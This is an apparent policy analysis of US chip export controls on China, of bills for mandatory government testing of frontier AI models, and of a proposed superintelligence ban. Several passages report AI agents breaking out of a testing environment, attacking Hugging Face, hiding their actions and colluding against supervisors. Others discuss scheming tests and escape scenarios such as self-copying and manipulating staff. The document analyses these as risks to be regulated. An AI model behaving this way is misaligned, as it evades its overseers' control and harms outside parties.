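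The Business Times considers Huawei's protected home market the best argument against the hawks, and one that still holds despite Huang's troubles. How much the protection helps Huawei depends on whether it is short of customers or of manufacturing capacity. If it could make more chips but lacked customers, shutting out Nvidia would help it immediately. If it already sells everything its suppliers can produce, more demand would raise its prices and pay for later expansion, but would not produce many more chips this year. In that case, limits on chipmaking machines matter more than limits on chips, because they also slow the expansion.

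The argument that losing Chinese sales would reduce research spending is weaker for Nvidia than it looks. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, as Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Because Nvidia's plans already assume no Chinese revenue, it can't lose much of its research budget if Congress makes that loss permanent. ASML has more to lose, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

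Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will have its effects. If the next two or three years of AI progress will decide the military balance, denying China chips now is worth it even if Huawei is stronger in 2035 as a result. If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, the country whose chips most of the world uses may end up ahead, and the former congressman's warning about satellites applies. Members of Congress seldom say which they expect, though Banks's talk of a single winner fits the first.

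### The rules from 2022 to the H200 decision

The Biden administration introduced the controls on October 7, 2022. Companies needed a license to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. The second limit mattered because AI training spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly share results. The Commerce Department also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories without permission.

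Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with connections slow enough to fall just outside the rule, and Chinese companies bought large numbers of them. In October 2023, Commerce stopped using connection speed as a test and measured processing power in ways that covered both chips. Nvidia then made the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them. In December 2024, Commerce added limits on advanced memory and more chipmaking equipment.

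Biden's last rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was published a week before he left office and went far beyond China. It sorted countries into three groups: about 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries remained cut off. The rule was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, but it would also have annoyed many governments that had done nothing wrong. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

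Trump then changed course twice on the H20. In April 2025 his administration required a license for it, which effectively stopped sales. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. The December terms for the H200 were similar, with a 25 percent share. The H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20 and is also good for training. A revenue share gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might oppose.

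In December, China hawks in both parties attacked the H200 decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, but they had no quick way to reverse it. The executive branch had made all of these changes since 2022. A company planning a factory, or a Chinese laboratory planning its next model, could not assume that any of the rules would last a year. The hawks concluded that Congress should write the limits into law.

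### The licenses and the November data center rule

Records that Mast released on November 19, 2026, gave supporters of chip restrictions new material. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which does not by itself bar sales to them. At its early 2026 pace, Huawei would need about nine months to ship as many chips as Commerce had approved.

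None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped selling H200s to China. The licenses therefore show what the administration was willing to allow rather than how much computing power China gained. Some H200s still reached China. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military had bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist.

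Chinese companies also commented on the proposed conditions for sales. In early 2026 Commerce sent the conditions to Nvidia, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, according to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reported by The Straits Times. Teter then joined a call with American agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. The conditions were supposed to protect the United States from some of the companies commenting on them. However, regulators routinely ask an industry to comment on its rules, and it was unclear whether Commerce changed anything as a result.

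The administration itself is divided. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Trump approved new curbs on those sales three times while Lutnick stalled. Five days after that report, on November 16, Commerce issued an interim rule on overseas data centers. Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to act, which supports the account that the department was reluctant.

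Under the older controls, a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet. The new rule, which took effect on November 19, addresses this gap by requiring companies to get a license for certain shipments to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in countries including China. A data center can also need a license for chips it already has if it starts supplying such a firm, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Commerce issued the rule and could withdraw it just as easily.

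### How the bills work, and how far they got

The GAIN AI Act was the hawks' main effort in 2025. Banks and Warren proposed that chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included the bill in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final law after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Banks has said Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

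The final law passed by 312 votes to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Those votes are almost no evidence of how members viewed GAIN AI, because they were voting on a package of more than 3,000 pages that authorized $900.6 billion. A senator who wanted to cast a protest vote over the removal of the chip provision would have had to vote against the military's whole budget.

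Mast introduced a more direct measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in the House in December 2025, days after the H200 announcement, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. The committee's version would require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses, and Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution. Congress reviews large arms sales in much the same way.

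This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, and his own administration will usually want to grant the license. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by overriding a veto. The 30 days' notice would still be useful, since members would learn about a license before the chips left. For the 2026 licenses, they got the figures months after Commerce had approved the sales.

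The bill's ban on the best chips would do more. Eastland reports that the version now in the defense package would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the November draft as permanent. If the ban started in late December 2026 and lasted only 18 months, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office, so he might get a chance to allow the sales himself. As described, neither version would stop him from licensing H200s.

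Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the ban would mostly hold him to his own position. The provision on remote access would place a greater burden on the industry. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed language to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centers, which would put the aim of the November rule into law.

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote use of a chip when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Export law was written for goods and technology that leave the country, and renting out a chip already in Malaysia sends nothing new across a border. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. Given the size of each party at the time, at least 150 members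 of each must have voted for it.

The Senate has not passed Lawler's bill, and McCormick's provision may make it less necessary. The House vote clearly meets the test for bipartisan support, but it was an easy vote. The bill would give Commerce a power without requiring the department to use it, so even a member who trusted the administration to keep selling chips could support it.

The Chip Security Act aims to curb chip smuggling. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in the Senate, while Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. One possible method is to time a chip's response to a message from a trusted server. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip moved from Singapore to Beijing, about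 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 30 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing response would be a reason to send an inspector.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia weakened that objection on November 30 by saying that companies renting out its chips abroad would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits. Such software may be easier to defeat than a feature built into the chip, but location checks are evidently possible. The White House had suggested exploring them in its July 2025 AI plan.

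The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to the foreign-made machines, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), which draws on Politico. The United States has leverage because many of these machines contain American parts or technology.

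The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that such measures were "unacceptable between partners," and Germany also objected. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complained that Washington wanted to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China. He has a point. The H200 decision made the MATCH Act harder to defend abroad, because an ally has less reason to give up sales when Nvidia gets licenses. ASML's finance chief argues that a cutoff would also push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. Negotiators have softened the bill slightly. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission.

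The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts "with significant bipartisan support," according to a July press report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). The BLADE Act, a Senate bill from later in 2026, has not advanced as far. Lawmakers circulated provisions from it in November as possible additions to the NDAA, but it is not among the three bills that Eastland says leaders approved.

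### What the Nvidia affair changed in Congress

Lau and colleagues recount that on October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang was close to a woman whom American intelligence officials had identified as a Chinese asset. The woman, Alice Huang, had been an executive at Megaspeed, which runs data centers from Singapore and had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities had been investigating the company since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of those chips to China. By Lau and colleagues' account, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back. He says he never believed she was a spy. China denies that she is one, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

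Congress cared more about how the Megaspeed case was handled than about the relationship. The Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. According to the House summary, Teter testified that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had let him speak to the investigators, and that they told him sharing details of an open case would be "highly unusual." On the day of Huang's return, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers that need a license. Members who had been willing to leave enforcement to Commerce now had a reason to write stricter duties into law.

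Huang's testimony then supported part of the hawks' case, because a company's inability to track its own chips is a fairly good argument for the Chip Security Act. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that the company had obeyed the rules. He said no company could stop smuggling alone because the supply chain was too complex. When McCormick asked about Nvidia's fast-growing sales in Singapore, Huang replied that knowing "our customers' customers" was harder. McCormick asked whether he had even tried.

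Republicans criticized him as sharply as Democrats did. Katie Britt of Alabama told reporters that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Republican-led committees rarely threaten a Republican president's commerce secretary with a subpoena, and Scott's committee did so a month before Democrats could have authorized one without Republican votes.

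The majority for chip controls existed before the scandal. Mast's committee had voted 42 to 2 nine months before the Times story, and by July all three bills were on their way into the Senate's defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The scandal mainly weakened the ability of Nvidia and the White House to fight the controls during the final negotiations. Teter had led a $10 million lobbying effort for sales to China and spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. That kind of access had helped get GAIN AI removed in 2025, but by late 2026 few members wanted to be seen helping Nvidia.

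### Where the defense bill stands

The House had passed its fiscal 2027 NDAA without comparable chip provisions, so supporters needed negotiators to accept the Senate's language. As of November 23, that language was still only a proposed amendment, Kasanmascheff reported. Johnson and Jeffries backed chip restrictions, and Thune called new limits highly probable. Scott was the last person whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's report the next day.

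The package therefore contains AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH, with what those sources call minimal changes, unless negotiators reopen the deal before they publish the text. They expected to do so within days. Both chambers must then pass the package, and Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign because he wants the bill's higher defense spending and money for the war with Iran, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. He gave that estimate before news of Scott's approval, which should raise the chance.

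Republican leaders also have a reason to finish before January. If they leave chips out, Democrats will write the next version, perhaps with limits on the H200 and more demands on Lutnick's Commerce Department. If they include the three bills, Commerce will still write the detailed rules and decide on individual licenses. Commerce stalled curbs the president had approved, so it could also be slow to carry out curbs that Congress imposed on him. The new Democratic chairs would have to use their subpoenas to find out whether it was delaying.

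## The case for mandatory federal testing of frontier models

Keeping chips out of China doesn't address the risk from dangerous models built in the United States. Some members of both parties therefore want a law requiring developers to submit their most capable models to outside testing, usually by the federal government and before release. Under Trump's June 2026 order, such testing is voluntary. By early December, neither chamber of Congress had voted on a bill to require it, and supporters disagreed about who should run the tests and whether a bad result should block a release.

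### Why supporters want government testers

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, told a House hearing in June 2025 that AI "should not be released until we know it's safe," whether it is American or Chinese (The Washington Times, 2025). A model that can teach someone to make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whichever country it comes from. His argument extends the hawks' worry about hostile technology to products that American companies sell at home.

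American law reaches American developers far more easily than foreign ones, though. MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer has a second bill, with the New York Republican Nick LaLota, that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download and run, so a criminal could still use one at home. Mandatory testing therefore makes most sense if American models are the first to gain each dangerous ability, which the White House also expects.

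Supporters also argue that companies can't certify themselves. The day Trump signed the June order, Gottheimer complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A company that judges its own model also loses sales if it finds a problem. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, because it spotted a danger in Mythos and restricted the model in April, though no law required it to. But the next company with a similar model had no duty to do the same.

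The argument from secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about bomb design is secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. To learn whether its model gives useful advice on a bomb, a company needs examiners who know the right answers, and many of them work at the Energy Department's laboratories. The argument is weaker for hacking, since private researchers can test a model against commercial software, though not against classified flaws.

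### How the break-ins and a resignation changed the pace

Most of the proposals predate the alarm of summer 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft two days after Trump's June order, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack over the internet, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Some researchers dislike calling these agents "rogue" because they were pursuing a goal that people had set, New Jersey 101.5 noted in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before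 powerful models go public*. That is still worrying, because it means an ordinary assignment can lead to a break-in.

Members reacted within days, unveiling a "kill switch" bill on July 23, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Their cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that a leading system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In August another cosponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, asked for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing AI systems, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes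 for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

A resignation then drew in members of Congress who had paid little attention. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that his employer and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. Within days Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI, and Cruz said on a daytime talk show, "This is scary stuff." Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, thought most politicians were hearing directly from a researcher for the first time.

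Hawley wrote to Altman that a subcommittee he leads, which normally deals with disaster management, was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Blumenthal sent Altman his own request for information the same day. Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, but Blumenthal's interest gives the inquiry a good chance of continuing under Democrats.

Other Republicans suspected a campaign. Cruz himself and Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism." Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. His motives have no bearing on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's system carried out two months before he resigned.

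Solender points out that crises have often produced bipartisan laws, such as the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 gun safety law. This crisis had produced letters, new bills and new groups of members. In November, House members from both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Lau and colleagues report that it had more than two dozen members and planned to help write bills and, after an AI failure, to use its members' contacts in companies and intelligence agencies to find out what had gone wrong and tell Congress. As an informal group, the caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it will learn only what those contacts choose to share.

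### What the four proposals would require

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and Gottheimer and Lawler's is the American AI Security Act. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors explain their bill in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The bill that Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz were negotiating can be compared only by their stated aims.

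| | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Gottheimer–Lawler | Klobuchar–Cruz talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger developers | "Covered foundation models," under Commerce Department rules | Focus on nuclear and biological threats |
| Who tests | Energy Department | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | NSA | Developers working with government experts |
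| Can the government block release? | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part | Yes, by emergency order | Generally yes, until the developer carries out NSA recommendations | Not public |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | None mentioned in press accounts | Not public |
| Sponsors | One Republican, one Democrat | Three of each party at introduction | One Democrat, one Republican | One Democrat, two Republicans |
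| Status | Sent to Senate Commerce in September 2025 | Sent to House Energy and Commerce and House Science in July 2026 | Sent to House Energy and Commerce and House Intelligence in November 2026 | No text by mid-September 2026 |

Two of the bills use the same compute threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, or around $140 million at two dollars an hour. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, but the threshold still excludes nearly every university and start-up.

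The threshold will become less reliable as engineers learn to get better results from less computing power. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Commerce official raise the threshold but not lower it. A dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold could therefore fall outside both bills until Congress acted.

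#### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no pass mark

Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program and give it any material it needed on request, including the model's code, training data and weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Testers could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and see what someone could do with stolen weights. They would also look for "scheming behavior," in which an AI system hides its abilities or tries to avoid shutdown.

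The department would then give the developer a report on the risks it had found. A developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model, because the ban on release applies only to those that don't take part or don't hand over material. The bill is therefore weaker than its minimum fine of $1 million a day suggests. It would mainly produce information for Congress. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

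If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Officials would have to study a government takeover, but Congress would have to pass another law to authorize one. Still, a Republican and a Democrat have named nationalization as an option in a Senate bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, may want a similar program. Three section headings in a draft bill from her Senate office match the core of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

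#### The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan would place developers in tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time it is released, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that it contains roughly five companies. These companies would have to retain a licensed private verifier who could see unredacted records at any time.

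The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, and if the model materially contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping control. It is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. On a simple reading, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack costing $100 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, which a popular model's benefits could easily exceed. Two honest verifiers could also disagree about how likely the attack was. Much would therefore depend on the regulations and the people applying them.

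A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, so the administration could no longer rely on other laws to do so.

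Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. Hawley and Blumenthal's ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, and the NSA's review would come before release. Neither would have directly prevented the Hugging Face attack, although Energy Department officials might have learned of the danger earlier by asking for information.

In November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in force. Developers would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement and let auditors examine it. These changes would add reporting duties but would not move testing into a government agency.

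#### The Klobuchar–Cruz talks

Klobuchar said she wanted to prevent AI from enabling catastrophic nuclear or biological threats, a narrower aim than the other sponsors described. She told The Wall Street Journal that developers would have to work with government experts to verify and test their models. She did not say what would happen to a model that failed. Roll Call reported that John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, doubted in September that any proposal was close to a vote.

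### A new model's path through Gottheimer–Lawler

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to certain new models before releasing them, along with information about their training, safety tests and planned release. The Commerce Department would write the rules that say which models qualify, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. The NSA would have 30 days after getting access to find out whether a model could enable a serious cyberattack or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

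Suppose the testers find in late March that the model can break into the software that runs water pumps. The agency takes its one extension, to April 30, to learn how reliably the model can do so. It then recommends that the developer block requests for such break-ins from ordinary users and offer the full version only to approved security teams. The bill calls these "recommendations," but the developer would generally have to carry them out before release.

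If the developer installs the block in a week, it can release the model in early May, but if the work takes until July, the release must wait until then. The 60-day maximum limits the NSA's review but not the time a company needs to fix what the agency finds. A developer could shorten the wait by giving the NSA access while its own engineers were still testing, provided the model did not change much before release.

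If the NSA has not finished by April 30, the developer can release the model, whereas under most licensing systems an agency can block a product by not responding. The rule protects companies from bureaucratic delay, but it makes the scheme depend on having enough testers. If four companies submitted models in the same week, the NSA might finish only two reviews, and the other two models would reach the public with their most dangerous abilities unexamined.

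A substantial modification would require another review before release. Companies update their models often, so Commerce's definition of "substantial" could matter as much as the 30-day limit. A definition that covered small improvements in coding would give the NSA a constant backlog of reviews, while one that exempted too many changes would let a developer get approval for a modest model and add dangerous abilities later.

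### Whether the government has enough people

Critics of the FRONTIER Act doubt that officials could do the work it would give them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, lists their duties, including reviewing incident reports, licensing verifiers and advising on emergency orders. The Commerce Department, which never finished the Biden administration's one reporting rule, would also have 180 days to write three sets of rules. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

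FedScoop reported that the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that already tests models. The sponsors' summary of the July bill doesn't list this funding, though Commerce could charge fees. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new money. That bill would give the Energy Department only 90 days to set up its program.

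Supporters of private verifiers say they would solve this shortage. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI told the Washington Examiner that not using them was the greater risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because the best methods will change. Private verifiers would let Commerce draw on outside experts it could not hire at government salaries. But Commerce would still need officials who could recognize a poor verifier, and some of the best-qualified verifiers will have worked for the companies they examine. The bill would ban verifiers that are not independent of the industry, which may leave few candidates at first.

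The NSA already has skilled hackers and the necessary clearances, so Gottheimer's plan needs fewer new institutions. But the NSA knows much more about computers than about pathogens, and it would need help from other agencies on biology. Utilities and hospitals would also have to defend themselves against the dangers that testing finds. Gottheimer wants more money and staff for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps them do this. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, roughly 3 percent more than the year before.

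### Delay and the burden on smaller companies

Gottheimer answers the complaint about delay by saying he wants to "win the race the right way." His deadline makes that reply more convincing than it would be from Hawley and Blumenthal, who set no time limit on the Energy Department's tests. If their requirement to "participate in the program" means finishing the tests, an overworked department could hold up a release for months without finding a fault. The FRONTIER Act would impose no routine wait. A developer could release a model on the day it published its report, but a verifier might then discover a danger after millions of people had access.

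Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, answers the objection that rules favor large companies by saying that the bill would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models." He is right about the audit and verifier provisions, because the revenue and spending tests exclude small firms. But when a company modifies another developer's model, the compute count includes the model's original training. A small company that adapted a very large open-weight model could therefore fall into the lowest tier and have to report on a system built mostly by others.

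Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create a bigger problem for such a company. It defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model, and it has no revenue test. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would be minor for Google but could bankrupt a ten-person firm within a week. Congress could fix this by exempting small firms or scaling the fine to revenue. An exemption would have to exclude open-weight models, because a small firm can remove a model's safeguards as thoroughly as a large one.

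### How an administration could misuse the power

An official who can block a model can use that power to favor friends or punish enemies. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's plan, a president who disliked a chatbot's political answers, or its developer's criticism of him, might press the NSA to find a cyber risk and recommend changes that took months. The public would have trouble judging the agency's reasons because the evidence would be classified. Both parties have cause to worry, since Democrats distrust Trump and Republicans will one day face another Democratic president.

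The FRONTIER Act has the most developed safeguards. The commerce secretary would have to give written reasons for an order and lift it once the risk had passed. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. A judge might still defer to the government on a question of national security, and a 45-day suspension could make a company miss a product launch even if it eventually won.

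Hawley and Blumenthal's bill reduces this danger by giving the Energy Department no power to fail a model. The department could still abuse its power to demand material. A company's weights and training data are among its most valuable secrets, and collecting them from every leading developer would give foreign spies another target. Chemical Facility Security News called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The bill is designed to lead to a larger program, since it would require the department to recommend a permanent system, but Congress would have to approve that system.

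The danger would remain even if Congress created no formal power. The administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and it could put informal pressure on companies that want federal contracts or chip export licenses. A law with deadlines, written findings and a right to go to court could leave a president less room for favoritism than he has now. That would depend mostly on the drafting, and the FRONTIER Act is much better drafted in this respect than the other two bills.

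### Where partners disagree

Republicans and Democrats who support mandatory rules disagree about who should enforce them. Roll Call reported that Trahan wants the Commerce Department in charge, "out in the open where the public can see it," instead of what she called the national security apparatus. Gottheimer, a fellow Democrat, would rely on that apparatus. Warner has proposed a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, according to Crowell & Moring. A member's choice depends partly on which danger worries them more. The NSA is better placed to test for military-grade hacking, while a civilian agency can publish more of what it finds.

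Obernolte and Trahan's cosponsors backed the bill for different reasons. Houchin emphasized staying ahead of adversaries, and Franklin wanted to protect smaller innovators from red tape. Subramanyam called the bill imperfect and "only the first step." Some Democrats want far more, including a ban on superintelligence that Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar have proposed. Modest requirements can attract Republicans to the FRONTIER Act, but each requirement Trahan adds to satisfy her party makes it harder for Obernolte to keep supporting the bill.

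None of these bills has yet shown substantial support in both parties, and no member outside their small groups of sponsors has had to vote on them. The new caucus could supply a few more sponsors. All the bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. Trahan could then move her version through a Democratic House without Obernolte, but she would still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature.

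## The case for banning superintelligence and seeking an agreement with China

Bernie Sanders and his allies want Congress to ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced models and seek an agreement with China so that nobody builds superintelligence there either. They think mandatory testing would fail with superintelligence, because it relies on developers being able to fix what testers find, and nobody knows how to control a system that can outthink the people supervising it. The politicians behind the plan are mostly progressive Democrats, but parts of the populist right agree with much of it.

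### Why supporters think nobody can win the race

Trump's claim to the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," reported in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would be true if the winner could control the system. A country that couldn't control it would gain nothing from building it first. A system better than people at nearly every kind of thinking would also be better at noticing their attempts to correct it. If its goals differed from its developers' goals, it might hide the difference during tests, copy itself onto computers they don't own, or talk an employee into helping it. Sanders says an escaped superintelligence would be a problem for all of humanity. "It will not be an American problem. It will not be a Chinese problem," he says in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026).

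The argument for a ban doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, the Associated Press reported. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are informed guesses, and nobody can check them against past cases. Still, a government that believed either figure would be foolish to accept the risk for a military advantage if its rival was willing to stop too. Much of the case therefore depends on China, because if China went ahead regardless, the US would give up the advantage by stopping and remove only part of the risk.

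Sanders's main evidence is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped their restrictions, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing and told one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. The attack shows that a leading company can lose track of its existing systems, which is a good reason to worry about more capable ones. But better isolation might have kept the agents in, so the attack doesn't show that control is impossible.

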